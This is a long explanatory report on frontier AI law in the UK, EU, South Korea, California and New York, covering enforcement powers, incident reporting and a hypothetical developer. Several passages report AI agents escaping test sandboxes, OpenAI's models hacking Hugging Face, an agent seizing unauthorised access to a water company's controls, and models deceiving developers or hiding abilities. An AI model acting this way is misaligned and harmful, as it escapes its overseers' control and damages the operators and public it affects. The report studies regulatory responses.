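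The inspectorate investigates first, and can demand the water company's records and ask why an energy-saving program could reach the main controls. Once regulations under the AI clause exist, investigators could also test the agent and establish how the company lost control of it. Larkfield may hold the best evidence, such as records of the model's reasoning or earlier tests in which it behaved the same way. Whether investigators could demand this evidence from Larkfield in California depends on how ministers write the regulations.

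The water company could be fined if it had not taken appropriate precautions, such as limiting the agent's access, or if it reported the incident late. With a turnover of £1 billion, it would face a fine of up to £40 million. Larkfield could be fined only if it had duties of its own, as a critical supplier or under the new regulations, and broke them. Neither company could be fined merely because the agent misbehaved. The water company could still sue Larkfield if their contract allowed it.

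If an engineer had noticed the agent's new access and removed it before any pump stopped, the company would not have to tell anyone. Larkfield's other customers would learn nothing about a fault their own agents might share.

### The complaint about scrutiny

Smith objects mainly to how ministers made the law. They introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected October 26 to be the only real chance to examine it. The timetable largely supports her view. The Commons had spent seven months on the bill and passed it before the clause existed. The two Lords committees that check bills for excessive ministerial powers and constitutional problems had already reported in July, according to UK Parliament's list of papers. Peers had one week to consider the clause after it was tabled.

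She was wrong that there would be no other chance, because the Commons has to agree to anything the Lords add. When MPs debated the amended bill, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would capture. According to Miller, the minister said he might have to write to her. MPs could question the clause, but the exchange shows that the government had not worked out how it would apply.

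Ministers can reply that the clause imposes nothing by itself. Industry will see the details in a consultation, and Parliament will vote on them. They can add that waiting for another bill would have left Britain without powers for a year or more while agents were already breaking into real systems. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, but a weaker one of leaving the definitions blank, because MPs and peers can accept or reject the regulations but not amend them. Parliament also accepted the power over chatbots in section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act on the promise that details would follow.

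The bill had apparently not become law by the start of December. Downing Street was still promising to pass it on November 30, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming" the following day. The law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that many of the bill's main reforms will need secondary legislation before they take effect, even after Royal Assent. The AI clause is one of the parts that will need it.

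## The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

Britain's cyber security bill mostly puts duties on organisations that use AI. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also puts duties on companies that develop AI models and offer them in the EU, wherever those companies are based. South Korea's AI Basic Act has done something similar since January 2026, with much smaller penalties.

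The AI Act is best known for its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Its rules on frontier AI are in a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter itself, through its AI Office.

### Which models pose a "systemic risk"

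A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market (a "provider") has some duties under the AI Act, and it also has safety duties if the model poses a "systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed that threshold in 2023, so it almost certainly covers every frontier model today, along with many weaker ones.

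Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, since better data or methods can make a small model more capable, but a developer can calculate it in advance. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it, so the Commission should hear about most large models before their release. Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a provider can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

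### What providers must do

Under Article 53, all providers must keep technical documentation of a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Open-source developers are exempt from these two duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. All providers, including open-source developers, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

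Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

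Most of these companies had promised much the same in Seoul, but the Act makes these steps compulsory and has a public authority judge whether a company has taken them. The Act sets no limit on acceptable risk, and it has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot reduce. A provider does not need anyone's approval before release. It tests its own model and decides whether to launch, though it may have to answer to the Commission later.

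### The code of practice

A duty to use "state-of-the-art" methods does not specify how many tests a company must run, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published on July 10, 2025. The Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the chapters on transparency and copyright help any provider comply with Article 53, while the third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies with duties under Article 55.

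Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies must convince the Commission that they meet their duties by other adequate means.

Under the safety chapter, signatories are expected to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The chapter also sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report on a serious incident, depending on the harm. Under these terms, calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" would not have helped Google much, because a model is on the market once a company supplies it commercially, even free of charge. The public might still have waited for information, because the full report goes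 to the AI Office and the code requires at most a published summary.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's current list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that in July 2026 Meta signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which does not cover model safety.

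Companies have two reasons to sign the code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether refusing to sign has had consequences for Meta, because the Commission did not name the companies that received its first requests.

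### From a request to a recall

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office still prefers these dialogues and uses its formal powers when they are not enough.

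The first formal power, in Article 91, is to request documents and information. A request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API, the interface through which other software uses it, or through other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses the Commission access can be fined, unlike a company that refuses AISI access.

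Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but ignoring one can lead to a fine. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

A provider can avoid such a demand by offering commitments of its own. The Commission may make them binding and close the matter without proving that the provider broke the law, much as it does in competition cases.

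The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaching the safety duties, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or denying access to a model. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

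Larkfield, the invented developer that left a cyberattack test out of its published report, would find the omission harder to hide in the EU. Its documentation has to include its evaluation results, so the AI Office could ask for all of them. The office would have to make that request first, but if Larkfield then left the test out again, it could be fined for the incomplete answer even if the model turned out to be safe.

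An insider could prompt that question, since staff and contractors can report a model provider anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its developer. Members of the public cannot use the Commission's general complaint form for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

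### What the AI Office has done so far

In March 2026, an AI Office official said that during the year of dialogue some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in the last week of August, less than a month after gaining the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues. The other covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

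Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". This could mislead a recipient, because companies do not have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, such as a finished chatbot, whereas Article 91 requires providers of models to supply the information.

The Commission's tone hardened in September after OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (full statement in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

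Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, convened the Act's scientific panel on October 9 to discuss the break-outs. The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many break-outs there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Both had replied by November 24.

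On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it had not fined any developer under these rules or announced an order against one.

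#### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this rules out a case about the break-outs. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

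Article 55 partly supports the Commission's case because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from using it. But that duty falls on providers, and a company becomes the provider of a particular model by putting it on the market. The Commission's case is therefore stronger if the model that broke out was already on sale in Europe than if it existed only inside the company. A court may have to decide whether the duty covers a model that has not been put on the market. The answer would affect other developers too, because they increasingly use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them.

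#### Staff

In the spring of 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July, the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). The office can also call on the scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

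#### Older models

Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one such model. Google will have replaced it several times by then, so regulators are unlikely ever to determine under the Act whether the company tested and documented it properly. The extra time matters less for safety because the most capable models on sale today came out after the cut-off and have no grace period.

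### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. The part that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready.

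The omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office can inspect a company's premises and interview people, which it cannot do under the articles on models alone.

One amendment made the Act stricter by banning, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

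The omnibus delayed the AI Act's rules for recruitment software, but it did not change the duties that apply to frontier models under Articles 53 and 55, or the date when enforcement of those duties begins.

### What the European Parliament can do

The European Parliament passed the Act jointly with the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Parliament cannot propose an amendment to the Act on its own, because in the EU only the Commission can introduce a bill of this kind. Once the Commission has introduced a bill, Parliament can change it a great deal. For example, the Commission's proposal for the omnibus did not include the ban on sexual images, which Parliament and the Council added after the Grok scandal.

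When they are not legislating, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) mostly ask questions. The staff figures for the AI Office are public because Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to deal with models like Anthropic's Mythos, and Virkkunen had to reply. Committees also question her in person, as the internal market committee did in April 2025 as part of an annual dialogue on how the Commission enforces digital law, according to IEU Monitoring (2025). Neither procedure lets MEPs tell her which company to investigate.

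MEPs have less power over company executives than over commissioners. Parliament can invite executives to a hearing but cannot punish them for staying away. In 2024 it did withdraw the access passes of Amazon's lobbyists, after the company turned down invitations to discuss conditions in its warehouses. Losing passes inconveniences a company that wants to influence legislation, and this was arguably a stronger response than the House of Commons managed against Dominic Cummings.

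Parliament can veto delegated acts, the secondary legislation through which the Commission can change the compute threshold. If the Commission tried to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, a majority of all MEPs could block the change within three months, or six if Parliament asked for more time, but they could not amend the figure. Parliament can also take away the Commission's power to change the threshold.

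The Commission sets the detailed procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines in implementing acts, which it adopts with a committee of national officials. Parliament cannot veto these acts. It can object that an act exceeds the Commission's powers, but the Commission may go ahead anyway.

MEPs have more influence over enforcement through the budget. Parliament and the Council agree the EU's annual budget, so MEPs can press for more posts at the AI Office or hold back some of the Commission's funds until it meets a condition. As a last resort, they can dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, but this is not a practical response to a slow investigation of one AI company.

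### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of the law supports the Korean AI industry, through measures such as research funding and data centres. Like the EU Act, it covers foreign companies whose AI affects people in the country, and it requires the larger ones without a Korean office to appoint a local representative.

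South Korea's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The government's decree also requires that the model use the most advanced technology and that its risks could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the science ministry reportedly knew of no model anywhere that met all three conditions. This is surprising because outside researchers had already estimated that some American models exceeded the compute threshold. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, and the ministry depends heavily on what they tell it.

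A developer whose model qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. These duties resemble those in Article 55 but are less detailed.

The maximum fine under South Korea's act is 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million in the EU. The Korean ministry can fine a developer for breaching the safety duties only after it has investigated, ordered the developer to correct the problem, and found that the developer disobeyed.

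The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027, and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as a death. The law has therefore not yet had a serious test. It may still affect what developers do, because a large company does not want to defy a ministry publicly in a country where it has millions of customers. But companies would feel the same pressure under a voluntary commitment.

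### Industry's objections to the EU Act

Before enforcement began, CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, said the code of practice places a disproportionate burden on AI providers (Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*). The Commission replies that the safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies and that following the code costs less than proving compliance another way. Its guidelines also say that a business that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases (European Commission's *General FAQ*). The objection is weak for the largest developers, because the Act mainly adds paperwork and possible punishment to their Seoul promises.

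Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is partly fair. The dispute over models in testing shows that even the Act's scope is unclear, and a company could spend heavily preparing for duties that a court later rules it never had. But the code reduces this uncertainty for companies that sign it, and Meta chose not to sign.

The Trump administration objects that the EU uses its technology laws against American companies. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the administration had already accused the Commission of forcing them to sign the code. The threshold applies regardless of nationality, to Mistral and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI. American companies bear most of the burden because they build most of the largest models. The Commission could still apply a neutral rule unfairly, which is one reason its choice of early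 cases matters. The first two companies in line for formal proceedings are both American, and both are among the companies that disclosed break-outs. Developers can respond to rules they dislike by keeping new models out of Europe, and every country with such a law faces the same risk.

### The case that the Act is too weak

Other critics think the Commission has too few people to do the job. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Even if all 38 new staff joined the safety unit, the unit would have only about half that number. The Commission can answer that it has outside experts to call on, though Christoph points out that few people are qualified to evaluate a frontier model.

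A second criticism is that the Act lets companies test their own models and release them without permission. Defenders could reply that licensing would be worse with the present staff, because every new model would have to wait for an office that cannot yet test them all. That supports building up the office first, but it gives no assurance about the models released in the meantime.

The most worrying problem is the speed of enforcement. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a precedent because the Commission itself enforces it against the largest platforms. The Commission opened its first case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that in November 2026 civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full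 enforcement of the AI Act.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He said an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a one-time fine. The Commission could also accept binding commitments from OpenAI or Anthropic within months if both sides wanted to settle quickly.

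## California and New York laws that bind companies to their own safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the state sue those that don't. Developers choose their own tests and safeguards, whereas the EU AI Act lets the European Commission judge whether a developer's safety tests are good enough. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws similar to California's, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

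SB 53 followed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, then asked a group of experts what a better law would look like. They proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that companies have much of the technical expertise, and that legislators who write detailed rules too early may write the wrong ones. The law therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check.

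Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Before SB 53, no law required xAI to follow its own safety policy. The company published one in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a coding model that violated it, as Drew reported from company documents in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. South Korea's law uses the same figure. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only large developers need a safety framework, and only they face the Act's penalties.

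The framework must address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have met these thresholds. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

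A company must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from models it uses only internally. The Act does not set the thresholds or define adequate safeguards.

A large developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. The company may leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the omissions and keep the full text for five years.

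Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Calling a public release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would therefore not postpone the report.

#### What companies tell the state

Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response. A large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

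Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as a loss of control or a theft of model weights that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

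#### Whistleblowers and false statements

Employees can report some of what companies leave out. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the Act, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The same protection applies to reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

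A covered employee is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes many engineers. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these late changes. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but it mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, so an engineer who thinks a lawful framework is dangerously weak may have nothing illegal to report.

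The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

#### Penalties

A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the committee analysis. The Act does not specify whether a missing safeguard counts as one violation or as a new one each day, which could greatly affect the total. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, although an employee can sue over retaliation.

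### How New York's RAISE Act differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher law. It originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It uses California's definitions and most of its wording. The main differences, from the text published by the New York State Senate, are these:

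| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
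| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Further rules | The legislature must change the main duties itself | The office can make rules and may require more disclosure |
| Registration | None | A statement every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection | None in the Act |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

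New York's rule-making power may be the most important difference between the two laws. If companies treat two paragraphs as enough to meet a requirement to write "in detail", the New York office can respond with a regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California legislators dropped the attorney general's rule-making power before they passed the bill. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

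New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration statement. The statement covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

### A promised safeguard that is missing at release

Suppose Larkfield is large enough for SB 53 to apply. Under its framework, a model reaches the "high" level for cyber risk if it can break into a well-defended network without human help. Larkfield promises not to release such a model until it has a system that monitors every account and blocks attacks as they happen. In June, Larkfield finds in testing that a new model reaches the high level. The monitoring system is two months behind schedule, but Larkfield releases the model anyway.

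To win a penalty, the attorney general has to prove that Larkfield is a large frontier developer, that the model reached the high level, that the framework required the monitoring before release, and that the monitoring was not in place. The Act does not require proof that the model hurt anyone or that Larkfield meant to break its promise, though a court might treat a deliberate breach as more severe.

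The model's risk level would normally be the hardest part to prove, because Larkfield designs and runs the tests, but here its own results establish it. If the company had recorded a lower level, the attorney general would need the underlying test records, which he could seek by subpoena, or an employee who could explain them.

Larkfield may commit a second violation if its transparency report claims that it followed the framework. It could argue that it made the claim in good faith, but that defence applies only to false statements and would not excuse the missing safeguard.

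Suppose that in May, before the release, Larkfield had replaced the promise with one to introduce monitoring "when practicable". The attorney general would probably have no case over the missing safeguard, because Larkfield would have complied with the framework in force. A company that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification.

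Because of those 30 days, Larkfield could change the framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new text almost a month later. The attorney general could argue that the public version still bound Larkfield on Tuesday, or that leaving it online misled people, but the Act does not settle this. Changing the framework after the release would not help Larkfield, because the release would already have broken the earlier version.

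### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the Act taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

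OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model.

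The clarification creates a problem for OpenAI. If it changed what the framework required, SB 53 obliged OpenAI to publish the modified framework and justify the change. Otherwise, the original text must already have had the meaning OpenAI gives it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, had read the documents and wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. In court, however, the attorney general would have to prove the breach, so the lack of a definitive test would probably help OpenAI.

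A court might interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. But judges are reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule. No court has had to choose between these approaches, because no official action under SB 53 over the release has become public. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

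### Why California sued OpenAI under other laws

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, SB 53 apparently did not require the company to tell the state, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the Act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is less certain, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

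According to the committee analysis, the legislature had limited several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Without that change, the escape itself might have been reportable. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished.

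Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI in early October (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). He sued the company on November 16. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

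CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The article does not mention SB 53. Attorney General Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

The choice of older law makes sense. SB 53 did require OpenAI's framework to address risks from internal use, but the attorney general would have had to identify a specific promise that OpenAI broke. An unfair competition claim lets him argue that the testing was unfair to the public, whatever the framework contained. He is also asking the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems, secure its testing environments and pay $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).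 SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a financial penalty, which would not require a company to fix anything.

### The incentive to write a vague framework

Like the law on misleading statements, SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. Larkfield's detailed commitment to monitor every account exposed it to a penalty. If it had promised "appropriate monitoring" instead, the attorney general would have had to prove that its monitoring was inappropriate, with no standard in the framework to judge it by. A careful company can therefore face more legal risk than a careless one because its rules are more precise.

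Stelling and colleagues had already given companies' frameworks low scores before SB 53, and the Act does little to raise the standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the Act basically asks a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. Newsom, who signed it, said it "does a little, not enough", according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

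ARI, an advocacy group, also objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, for example, came from a watchdog group reading public documents. SB 53 gives no state body a routine right to examine a model or see its full test results, while the AI Office in Brussels can demand both.

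Supporters can reply that publication exposes vague commitments. Because OpenAI had published its framework, outsiders could compare the release with it, and the company had to explain publicly what it thought it had promised. The duty to publish and justify changes also addresses the unannounced revisions that Zhu found, though a company can still weaken its framework openly. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 should not be the last such law, and evidence from this kind of disclosure can be a basis for future ones.

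This is a good argument for passing the law, but evidence improves safety only if somebody acts on it. California took one step in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills that set up a framework for independent audits and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. That report does not mention any requirement that frontier developers hire an auditor. SB 1047 had included outside audits, and Wiener predicted in February that they could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

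The state's first annual reports on incidents and on whistleblowers' disclosures will cover the period up to January 2027. The incident report may contain very little, because few incidents meet the definition.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

A valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws. They put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. In December they gave up on adding a ban to the annual defence bill after opposition from Democrats and several Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

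On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported an objection from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, that an executive order cannot block states. He was right that an order cannot repeal a state law, so this one depends on lawsuits and financial pressure.

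The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but Commerce's review of state laws had stalled by May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

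xAI and the Justice Department also sued over Colorado's law. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Courts have therefore not yet tested the administration's arguments against the original law. The lawsuits may have added to the pressure to replace it, but Governor Jared Polis had had doubts about it since he signed it in 2024.

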